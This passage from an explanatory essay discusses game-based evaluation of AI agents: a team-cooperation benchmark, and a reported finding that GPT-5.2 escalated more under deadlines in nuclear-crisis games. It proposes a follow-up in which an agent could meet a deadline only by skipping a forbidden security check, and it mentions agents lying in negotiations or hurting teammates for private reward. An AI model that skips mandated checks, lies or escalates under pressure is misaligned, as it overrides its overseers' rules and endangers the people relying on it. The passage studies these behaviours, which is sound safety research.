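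The benchmark puts agents into random teams and identifies those whose teams do better than expected. If teams with a certain agent average 60 points and comparable teams without it average 50, the agent is probably a good teammate, even if it does nothing impressive by itself. Softmax plans to add human participants, which would show whether an agent that works well with other programs also works well with people.

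When a whole team shares one score, a completely selfish agent would cooperate as well as a generous one of equal skill, since helping the team is also the best way to raise its own score. The test measures whether an agent can cooperate, which matters because a well-meaning agent that can't coordinate may also do harm. To learn whether the agent is selfish, researchers could sometimes offer it a private reward that would hurt its teammates more than it helped the agent.

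### Finding behaviour worth testing elsewhere

Despite these problems, games are good places to discover conduct that nobody had thought to look for. A researcher can put a model under pressure for hundreds of turns, give it rivals and secrets, and let it behave badly without hurting anyone. Few companies would let an untested agent run a real negotiation to see whether it lies, and researchers can safely test an agent's conduct in a nuclear crisis only in simulation. If something odd happens in a game, the researcher can often replay it from a saved position.

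A discovery can be useful without a large likelihood ratio if it suggests a better experiment. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is an example. A safety test without time pressure could have led researchers to conclude that the model was restrained. The 21 games were enough to raise the possibility that a deadline changes its behaviour, but too few to establish it. The follow-up needs new data, because a researcher who looks through many games for something striking will sometimes find a coincidence.

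The follow-up could use a task unrelated to war or games, such as preparing a software release under instructions that forbid the agent to skip a slow security check. The agent would have plenty of time in half the trials, but in the other half it could meet the deadline only by skipping the check. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated much more under a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about the same level with or without one. If conduct carries over, a tight deadline should also make GPT-5.2 skip the check more often, and should affect Claude much less. If both models respond to the deadline in the same way, or neither does, the difference between them was probably specific to the crisis game.
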